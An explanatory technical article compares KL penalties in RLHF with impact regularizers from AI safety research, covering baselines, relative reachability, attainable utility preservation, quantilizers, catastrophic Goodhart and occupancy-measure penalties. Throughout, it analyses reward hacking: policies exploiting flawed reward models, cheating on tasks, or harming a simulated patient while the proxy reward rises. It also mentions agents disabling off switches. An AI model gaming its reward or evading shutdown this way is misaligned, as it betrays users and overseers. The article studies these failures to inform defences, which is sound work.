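# KL penalties in RLHF as a form of impact regularization

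## What the KL penalty is and what impact measures are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. People compare responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Most versions subtract a penalty from the score, and the penalty grows as the language model drifts from a fixed earlier version of itself. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory.

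Impact measures, also known as impact regularizers, come from separate research on agents that act in a physical or simulated world. They also subtract a penalty from the reward, but the penalty is for changing the world more than some default course of events would have. Researchers proposed them to guard against damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Whether the KL penalty does a similar job for language models depends on what each penalty measures.

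### The RLHF objective

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, is a standard example of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. Hired labelers wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them by supervised learning. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to give higher scores to higher-ranked responses. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the fine-tuned model toward higher scores.

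In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Here an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the situation is the text so far. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which training optimizes in place of what the designers want. The two can differ considerably. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose judgments were not in the training data, the models predicted which of two responses a labeler preferred about 70% of the time, though some of the shortfall presumably reflects disagreement among the labelers. A policy heavily optimized for such a score may learn to produce responses that score well but fail the designers' purpose, which is called reward hacking. These responses can be as crude as repeated text or a sudden switch of language.

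The KL penalty is a brake on this. Write π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference policy, the fixed model that π should stay near. For a given prompt, with y ranging over possible responses, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the log of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

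The KL penalty depends on the order of the two policies. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that putting the trained policy first makes the penalty large when that policy gives substantial probability to something unlikely under the reference. Suppose a response with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 comes to make up half of the trained policy's output. That response alone adds 0.5 × ln 5,000, or about 4.3 nats, to the penalty. The penalty for dropping a response is much smaller. If the trained policy never gives a response with reference probability 10%, and keeps all the others in proportion, the penalty is about 0.1 nats. With the order reversed, it would be infinite.

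Training then looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward, the expectation E runs over responses from π, and the coefficient β sets the price of each nat of drift. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, gather the reward and the reference probability into a single logarithm. The objective becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on the same material, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by exp(r/β), and rescale. (The formula also has the shape of Bayes' rule with π_ref as the prior, a reading that gives *RL with KL penalties is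 better viewed as Bayesian inference*, from 2022, its title.)

The constant Z cancels when comparing two responses. The odds of the first over the second under π* are their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the first response's reward minus the second's. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, uses this relation to explain how hacking arises. Because the factor is exponential, the odds are very sensitive to β.

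Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. An ordinary one has reference probability 0.9 and reward 0. A better one has reference probability 0.0999 and reward 1. The third is an exploit with reference probability 0.0001, which is useless to readers but mistakenly gets a reward of 5 from the reward model. The optimal policy divides its output as follows.

| β | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | KL divergence from the reference |
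|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 2 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.11% | 0.02 nats |
| 1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.25% | 0.12 nats |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57% | 4.8 nats |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 seems worthwhile, because the better response becomes more likely by seven percentage points and the exploit remains rare. Halving β again, to 0.5, raises the exploit's multiplier, exp(5/β), from about 148 to about 22,000. The exploit then makes up most of the output, and the better response becomes less likely. The formula doesn't distinguish an exploit from a real improvement, since it uses only each response's reference probability and score.

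### Where the penalty came from

The penalty came to language models from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a recurrent neural network trained to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered and had no consistent theme, so they fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning with rewards based on rules of music theory, and penalized its KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL, which is the objective above divided by β, with β written as c. The paper's subtitle calls the method "conservative fine-tuning".

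Jaques and colleagues added the penalty because they distrusted both hand-written rewards, which are often incomplete, and data, which can carry its own biases. Earlier projects had used pretraining only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what the network had learned. With the penalty, the new melodies followed the rules better and listeners found them more pleasing. In a second experiment, on generating molecules, the penalty raised the share of chemically valid outputs. Jaques and colleagues took the mathematics from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its task reward while keeping its deviation from a prior policy small.

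Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to GPT-2 and to rewards learned from human comparisons. They gave three reasons for it. First, it acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the output varied. Second, it stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, which matters because the reward model may have been trained only on samples from the original policy. Third, it was part of the task definition in their style tasks, such as continuing a story in a positive and happy way. Labelers rated the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and relevant by holding the policy close to the original model.

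They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it. A controller computed the relative error e = (KL − target)/target, clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e, so each update changed β by at most 2%. This raised β to pull the policy back when the divergence was above the target, and lowered β when it was below. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of about 24 tokens. The summarization runs used a fixed β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

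The same experiments give some idea of how closely real training follows the formula for π*. On a test task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling. After two million training episodes, their policies still earned much less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. So training moves the policy toward π*, but a given run may stop well before reaching it.

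InstructGPT used the supervised model as the reference and applied the penalty at every token, in order "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". (A variant also mixed in some of the original pretraining data, to limit the loss of other abilities.) The per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the usual implementation, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy receives the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, and the penalty at each token. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty toward a reference policy.

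### The side-effect problem

Impact measures address a different problem, side effects, which are changes to the world that an agent's task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives the example of an agent rewarded only for moving a box. If a vase is in the way, the agent will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't change its reward. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for breaking vases, but that penalty won't protect other objects. Amodei and colleagues suggested a more general remedy, an "impact regularizer" that either penalizes any change to the environment or gives the agent a limited budget of impact. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of the world may already reflect human preferences.

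Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the later proposals:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b).

Here s is the current state of the world, R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They think of the ideal reward as a task part plus an environment part. Designers usually get the task part roughly right. The environment part would have to list everything that ought to stay as it is, and the penalty is a coarse substitute for that list.

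### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state of the world. It works if only the agent changes anything. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause, and the agent may act to prevent them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares) in which a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Under some penalties with this baseline, the agent removed the dish from the belt on its way to an unrelated goal, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change.

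The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their test, a vase on the belt breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the inaction world, an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under several of the penalties they tried, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

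*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that moment. Each action is penalized once, so after the rescue the agent can do nothing and leave the vase safe without further penalty. To detect delayed effects, the comparison has to run both branches forward with the agent idle in each. If the agent places a vase on the belt, for example, the vase breaks later, and only in the branch where the agent put it there.

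Some difficulties remain even then. Lindner and colleagues point out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For example, an agent might open the front door to go shopping, when the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With forward simulation, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and the penalty remains whether or not the agent then closes it. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent is driving on a winding road, inaction at any moment means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty relative to that baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behavior, not as a standard of good performance.

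### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

The deviation measure d must quantify the difference between two states of the world. One simple choice is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But any irreversible act then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at all possible states instead. Let reach(x, z) be 1 if x and z are the same state, 0 if the agent can never get from x to z, and, in the discounted version, smaller the more steps the trip takes. The deviation of the current state s from the baseline b is the average loss of reachability over every state z:

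d(s, b) = average over z of max( reach(b, z) − reach(s, z), 0 ).

According to Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization*, the hope behind the approach is that an agent that can still reach many states can probably still reach the right one, even if its designers initially misjudged which one that was.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble the true objective. For each of them the agent estimates Q_i(s, a), the most it could earn on that function after taking action a in state s, and compares this with Q_i(s, ∅), the most it could earn after doing nothing. The penalty is

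Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

usually divided by Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅) to keep its scale steady. Gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so for free.

A box-pushing world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) shows how the deviation measures behave. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good; on a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues ran, the agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. It took the short route both with no penalty and with a penalty that measured only the difficulty of returning to the baseline state.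 That penalty was at its maximum on both routes because the agent can't fully undo either push. It can return a box on the right to its old square, but doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the exact original state is out of reach. With relative reachability or attainable utility as the measure, the agent took the longer route, since a box in the corner rules out many more future states than a box moved to the right.

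Turner and colleagues got the careful behavior in a similar level using randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, and as few as five were enough. They still had to choose the weight λ. When λ was too small, the side effects came back. When it was above 1, the agent never went to the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing was larger than the reward of 1.

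## Reasons to read the penalty as an impact regularizer, and two rival readings

Calling the KL penalty an impact regularizer can mean three things. It can mean that the RLHF objective has the structure of a reward with an impact penalty, that the KL penalty came out of research on impact measures, or that the KL penalty prevents the kind of damage impact measures were meant to prevent. The third claim matters most for safety, and it doesn't follow from either of the others.

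### Form and history

The general form from Lindner and colleagues, R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b), lines up with the RLHF objective term by term.

| Term | Impact regularizer | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | R_spec, which the designer wrote down | r, the reward model's score |
| Weight | λ | β |
| Baseline | b, a state of the world | π_ref, a distribution over actions |
| Deviation | d, between two states | KL divergence, between two distributions |

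The last two rows show the mismatch. An impact measure depends on what an action changes, while the KL penalty depends on how much likelier the action has become. If a model runs a command that deletes a folder, the penalty is the same whether the folder holds scratch files or someone's only family photographs, as long as the two policies' probabilities for the command are the same in both cases.

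The mismatch is smaller for a model that only writes text. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats RLHF as a process in which each token is added to the text so far and the reward depends only on the finished text. In this setup, the finished text is the final state of the world, so a distribution over responses is also a distribution over outcomes. The mismatch returns once somebody acts on the text or the model runs commands.

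The per-token penalty also resembles the stepwise inaction baseline. At each token it compares the trained policy with the reference policy given the same text so far, including anything odd the trained policy has already written. After an unusual opening, the policy can continue as the reference would without further penalty, so the penalty gives it no incentive to undo what it wrote. The reference is also easier to compute than inaction, because a reference model gives a probability for every next token after any text. Victoria Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that doing nothing usually has a clear meaning in toy environments but not in the real world.

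The historical claim that the KL penalty came from impact regularization has little support. Jaques and colleagues took the penalty from KL control in 2016, before relative reachability or attainable utility preservation existed. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also trace the objective to Jaques's work. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor the InstructGPT team gave side effects as a reason for the penalty. Dario Amodei co-wrote both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, so the idea of an impact regularizer was available to that team, but none of these accounts derives the KL penalty from it.

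### Human norms in the reference policy

The best argument about function starts from a weakness of impact measures. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about human values. In an example she credited to Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters if the water was special in some way but not if it was ordinary, and no measure of physical change can distinguish the two cases without information about what people want. Designers could add that information, for instance by giving some reachable states more weight than others, but Krakovna was unsure whether this would be easier than learning human values in general.

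The KL formula is as neutral as relative reachability, but the KL penalty also draws on information about what people find acceptable, which relative reachability lacks. The reference policy supplies this information. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and usually from demonstrations too, so it gives low probability to much of what people would find bizarre or unacceptable. A policy that moves toward such responses incurs a large penalty, and nobody has to list them in advance.

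The argument assumes that people would object to outputs that are rare under the reference model, which is only roughly true. People often write flattery and confident mistakes but seldom write original proofs, so the penalty falls heavily on an original proof and only lightly on flattery.

### How much a small divergence rules out

Suppose the norms are in the reference, so that it almost never produces some harmful kind of response. How far can training raise the probability of that kind? Let A be the set of harmful responses, with probability q under the reference policy and p under the trained policy. The KL divergence splits exactly into four parts:

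KL(π‖π_ref) = p · ln(p/q) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + p · KL_A + (1−p) · KL_rest.

KL_A is the divergence between the two policies when both produce a response in A, and KL_rest is the same for responses outside A. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves a bound:

p · ln(p/q) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref).

A policy reaches the bound if it raises the total probability of A without changing the proportions within A or the proportions outside it.

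If an event has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows the trained model to raise that probability to about 1.2%, a twelve-thousandfold increase. One nat allows about 9.5%, and 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for positive sentiment, allows about 76%. Making the event a thousand times rarer under the reference model only lowers the limit at 1 nat from 9.5% to 5.9%, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the reference probability. Training will approach these limits only if the reward model scores the harmful responses highly, which is the case the penalty is meant to guard against.

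The divergence in the training objective is also an average over prompts, so an average of 0.1 nats could consist of 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. The event's overall probability would still be within the 1.2% limit, but its probability on the affected prompts could be 76%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a related limit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as software tests, replaces the reward model. Responses score 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, and some wrong responses pass. In the paper's idealized model, training never lowers the penalized objective, so the divergence can't exceed the gain in the pass rate divided by β. If the pass rate starts at 40% and β is 0.1, the policy stays within 6 nats of the reference. The paper then bounds the change in the probability of wrong but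 accepted responses by the square root of half the divergence. At 0.1 nats, that allows a rise of 22 percentage points, which is much looser than the bound above for rare events.

Their main objection is that the penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the check accepts two kinds of response, one correct and one wrong. Swapping which kind is correct would change neither the rewards nor the reference policy, so training would proceed the same way. If training made the wrong kind rarer before the swap, it would make the correct kind rarer after it. Therefore, no method that relies only on the training record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses. Moya and colleagues avoid this limit with audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted responses are correct.

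The proof works only if both labelings are possible. If we know that the reference rarely makes a certain kind of error, we can rule one of them out, and the argument from human norms provides this kind of knowledge. If the reference often makes the error, the penalty does not protect against it and may even make it harder for the policy to unlearn it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a method from safety research, also relies on staying close to ordinary human behavior. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f, weighted by the base distribution. In one of MIRI's examples, a system tasked with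 curing cancer could reduce cancer rates by increasing some other terminal illness. People would almost never choose that plan, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it either.

Picking from the top tenth multiplies the probability of any action by at most ten, so the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. This holds for any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought to write down. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why no other strategy has a better guarantee. If a strategy multiplies some action's probability by more than ten, the hidden cost might fall entirely on that action. A quantilizer has the highest expected utility among strategies that respect the limit, because it gives the best actions the full multiplier until the probability runs out.

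A KL limit is much weaker than a quantilizer's limit because it applies to the average log probability ratio, not to the ratio for every action. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference on common responses and move far from it on a rare one. For example, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of actions has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from its base distribution. If an event has a one-in-a-million probability under that distribution, the quantilizer keeps it at or below one in 100,000. A policy that only has to stay within 2.3 nats can raise the same event's probability to about 20%.

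If the reward is bounded, the optimal KL-penalized policy can raise the probability of any response only by a limited factor. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, which can't exceed exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Quantilizers have problems, some of which the KL penalty shares. The base distribution has to be safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building a quantilizer by asking a language model what a good and capable person would do, sampling many answers and keeping the best. The more samples it draws, the more likely it is to select something outside the trusted range, such as the output of a deceptive AI that the model is imitating. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* raises a further doubt about references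 that only predict a trusted policy. Repetition is also a problem, because a quantilizer that picks from the top half at each of twenty steps can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times more likely. A language model would therefore have to rank whole responses rather than tokens.

The guarantee also assumes that anything the utility function leaves out can only be a harm. Carey points out that ordinary actions may have large hidden harms and large hidden benefits that cancel on average. A quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. If both the harms and the benefits can be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guaranteed minimum.

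### When rare events carry most of the reward

The rare-event bound limits how often an event happens, but not how much it matters. Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty can therefore fail completely if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

The construction raises the total probability of responses whose reward is above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because each of those responses earns more than t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which their probability rose. Suppose the probability of a reward above t was originally 1/t³, and take c = 10. With a threshold of 10,000, the policy produces these responses one time in a thousand, and the divergence is about 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the divergence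 is about 0.0003 nats, and the gain is still at least about 10. If the reward had a light tail, with probability e^−t of exceeding t, the same gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

Some policies can therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference. If true value is light-tailed, its average can't rise much at such a small divergence, so all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result also covers KL penalties on the states a policy visits rather than on its actions. The same mathematics applies to harm. If harm is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can be very close to the reference and still do far more expected harm. A quantilizer could not, because it multiplies the reference's expected harm by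 at most 1/f.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the average true value grow without limit.

To test whether real reward models are heavy-tailed or light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal, so light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences, but they found no sign of the enormous rewards at small KL divergence that the theorem needs.

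Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Gao and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that true performance falls when training goes too far, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors also tend to be bad ones. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary training with a fixed β to increase both reward and divergence instead. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as the controller of Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy can then gain reward by making its rare hacks more extreme. A bounded reward prevents this, but it would be a poor fit for a task like stock trading, where a few huge gains and losses matter.

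### A prior to update, or an aid to training

Korbak and colleagues instead read the penalty as part of Bayesian inference. In their view, fine-tuning updates a prior, the reference policy, on the evidence that the reward provides, and the penalty makes the optimal policy equal the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring response, or a few that tie, which they call distribution collapse. They stress that collapse is separate from reward hacking, because even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they would not want a language model that always gave its single best output. For example, if a model should never curse, the posterior removes every response that contains a curse and leaves the others in their original proportions. If the reference curses in 10% of its responses, the posterior's KL divergence from it is about 0.1 nats.

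On a more practical reading, the penalty is an aid to optimization. It keeps the output varied, so training keeps exploring, and it slows the policy's changes enough that the reward model stays accurate or a team can retrain it on new samples. Two of the three reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave fit this reading, which gives closeness to the reference no value in itself. If designers want ten different answers to a question, they can reward variety directly, and for a sum or a shortest route they may want the best answer every time.

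Korbak and colleagues accept that for tasks such as translation one might care only about the best output, but they note that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is. They also point out that maximizing reward without a divergence term leads to degeneration, while Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimizes a divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the usual penalty. This is good evidence that the divergence term is responsible for much of the success, but the practical reading predicts that too. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β. The view also doesn't yet explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues.

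The three readings differ most clearly when the reward is perfect. If the penalty is an impact regularizer, it would then be unnecessary, because the reward would already count every side effect. If it is an aid to optimization, it would be useful only during training, while on the Bayesian view it would stay.

When the reward is imperfect, the readings differ over whether a team may replace the reference policy with the current policy partway through training. If the penalty is meant to slow the policy down, this is reasonable. If it is an impact regularizer, the replacement moves the baseline, so the penalty no longer counts earlier drift. On the Bayesian view, the next round counts the same evidence again. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds by another exp(Δr/β), so n rounds have the same result as one round with β divided by n. In the earlier example with three responses,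 one round at β = 2 leaves the exploit at 0.11% of the output, while four rounds at the same β, each with a new reference, bring it to 57%.

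## Whether staying close to a reference policy limits effects on the world

Suppose an agent on a company's server can either archive an old database or delete it, and the reference policy does each half the time. A trained policy that always deletes the database has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the reference. Now suppose the reference would answer a factual question in verse one time in a billion. A policy that always answers in verse has a divergence of at least 20.7 nats, so its KL penalty is about thirty times larger than the penalty for deleting the database, even though the user learns the same thing from verse as from prose.

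The example is a little unfair, because a reference policy that deletes the database half the time is already unsafe. The KL penalty can serve as an impact measure only if similar action probabilities lead to similar effects and the reference policy is a safe default, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

### Similar actions, different outcomes

Informal debate about how much safety the KL term provides mostly concerns the link between actions and effects. Optimists start from a thought experiment in which someone asks a powerful optimizer to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows the building up. Game-playing agents of the 2010s often found such solutions, and language models seem to do so less. One possible reason is that methods such as PPO limit how much each update can change action probabilities. A model trained this way probably won't try a shocking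 plan unless similar plans have already earned reward. But even on this view, designers would ideally limit changes in the distribution of outcomes rather than actions.

The divergence for a whole response covers its conclusion as well as its wording, so the KL penalty constrains somewhat more than skeptics claim. They argue that it works mostly at the level of sentences, preventing gibberish but hardly affecting longer plans, so a model can write several paragraphs of natural prose that end in cheating on the task. Still, if the reference already cheats on 5% of hard tasks, a policy that always cheats on them is only about 3 nats away.

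Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, put the distinction between actions and outcomes into mathematics. They use a policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that it visits over time:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ].

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The usual KL penalty compares what the two policies would do in the states that the trained policy visits. An occupancy penalty also compares how often each policy visits those states.

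A small change in a policy's actions can make a large difference to the states it reaches. Suppose a machine is either working or permanently broken. The proxy reward is higher in the broken state, so training raises the probability that the machine breaks at each step from 0.1% under the reference policy to 0.2%. The two policies differ by about 0.0004 nats at each step while the machine works. With γ = 0.999, the share of discounted time the machine is broken rises from about half to about two thirds.

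Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment like this to prove that action penalties give almost no general guarantee. Their theorem covers KL and every other f-divergence (a measure that compares two distributions using the ratio of their probabilities), averaged over steps and rescaled in any way. For each such penalty, there is an environment where the proxy correlates with the true reward, yet some policy improves the penalized objective while earning less true reward than the reference policy.

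Whether the divergence is averaged or summed matters here. In the machine example, the sum over the whole discounted run is about 0.13 nats. Because the policies differ only in their actions, limiting this sum also limits how far the distribution of states can move. But a long task reaches such a limit quickly. At 0.01 nats a step, 1,000 steps add up to 10 nats, which is enough under the rare-event bound to make a one-in-a-million outcome likely.

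### A guarantee from occupancy measures

The positive result of Laidlaw and colleagues uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between occupancy measures. This is the average of μ_π/μ_ref over the states and actions that the trained policy visits, minus 1. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ > 0 over the states and actions that the reference visits. If we measure each policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations of the reward concerned, then

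true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ).

To prove it, they subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy, with both rewards in standard units. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ², so the remainder can add at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) to the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, that limit is 0.6, so a policy that gains 0.9 standard deviations on the proxy must gain at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 on the true reward.

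The χ² divergence also limits rare events much more strictly than KL does. At a χ² divergence of 1, which implies a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats, an event with a reference probability of one in a million can rise to about 0.1%. A KL limit of 0.69 nats alone would allow about 7%. The χ² limit equally restricts excellent outcomes that the reference rarely reaches, so the method suits references that are already capable.

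The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference sometimes visits. In some environments, no such policy can bring the lower bound above zero, even though better policies exist. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the guarantee's worst-case protection weak. They train the policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This leads to a similar penalty based on χ², and they report better worst-case results in five environments. But the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward for states and actions the reference never visits, so the true reward could be arbitrarily bad there.

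### Tests of the two kinds of penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF on a small language model. For each penalty, they tried a range of coefficients with five random seeds each, and reported the median true reward at the best coefficient. They couldn't compute occupancy divergences directly, so they ran the learned and reference policies in the environment and trained a second network to tell which policy each visit came from. The network's output estimates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures.

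The insulin task shows the problem with action penalties most clearly. The agent chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient who has type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

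| True reward | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | State-action occupancy KL | State-action occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The action penalty prevented the disaster in the insulin task, but it also prevented any improvement over the reference policy. With the occupancy penalties, the agent came close to the −43.4 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic control, the action penalty worked nearly as well as the others, and a χ² penalty on states alone did worse, at −2.18. These results make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose each coefficient using the true reward, which designers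 can't normally see.

If a hack earns more proxy reward than the improvement the designers want, and is also closer to the reference policy, no KL coefficient will make the objective favor the improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a more general tension between suppressing hacks and permitting real improvement. It proposes an alternative that doesn't use a reference policy. The agent forecasts how learning from a new experience would change its behavior, and discards the experience if the changed behavior would score lower than its current behavior under its current estimate of reward. The agent needs some initial data free of hacking to learn what progress on the task looks like.

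### Chatbots and agents with tools

Laidlaw and colleagues view the ordinary penalty more favorably for chatbots. If a model gets one prompt and writes one response, the prompt is the only state and the response is the only action, so the action and occupancy divergences are equal. If each token counts as an action instead, the KL versions of the two divergences are still equal up to a constant factor, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

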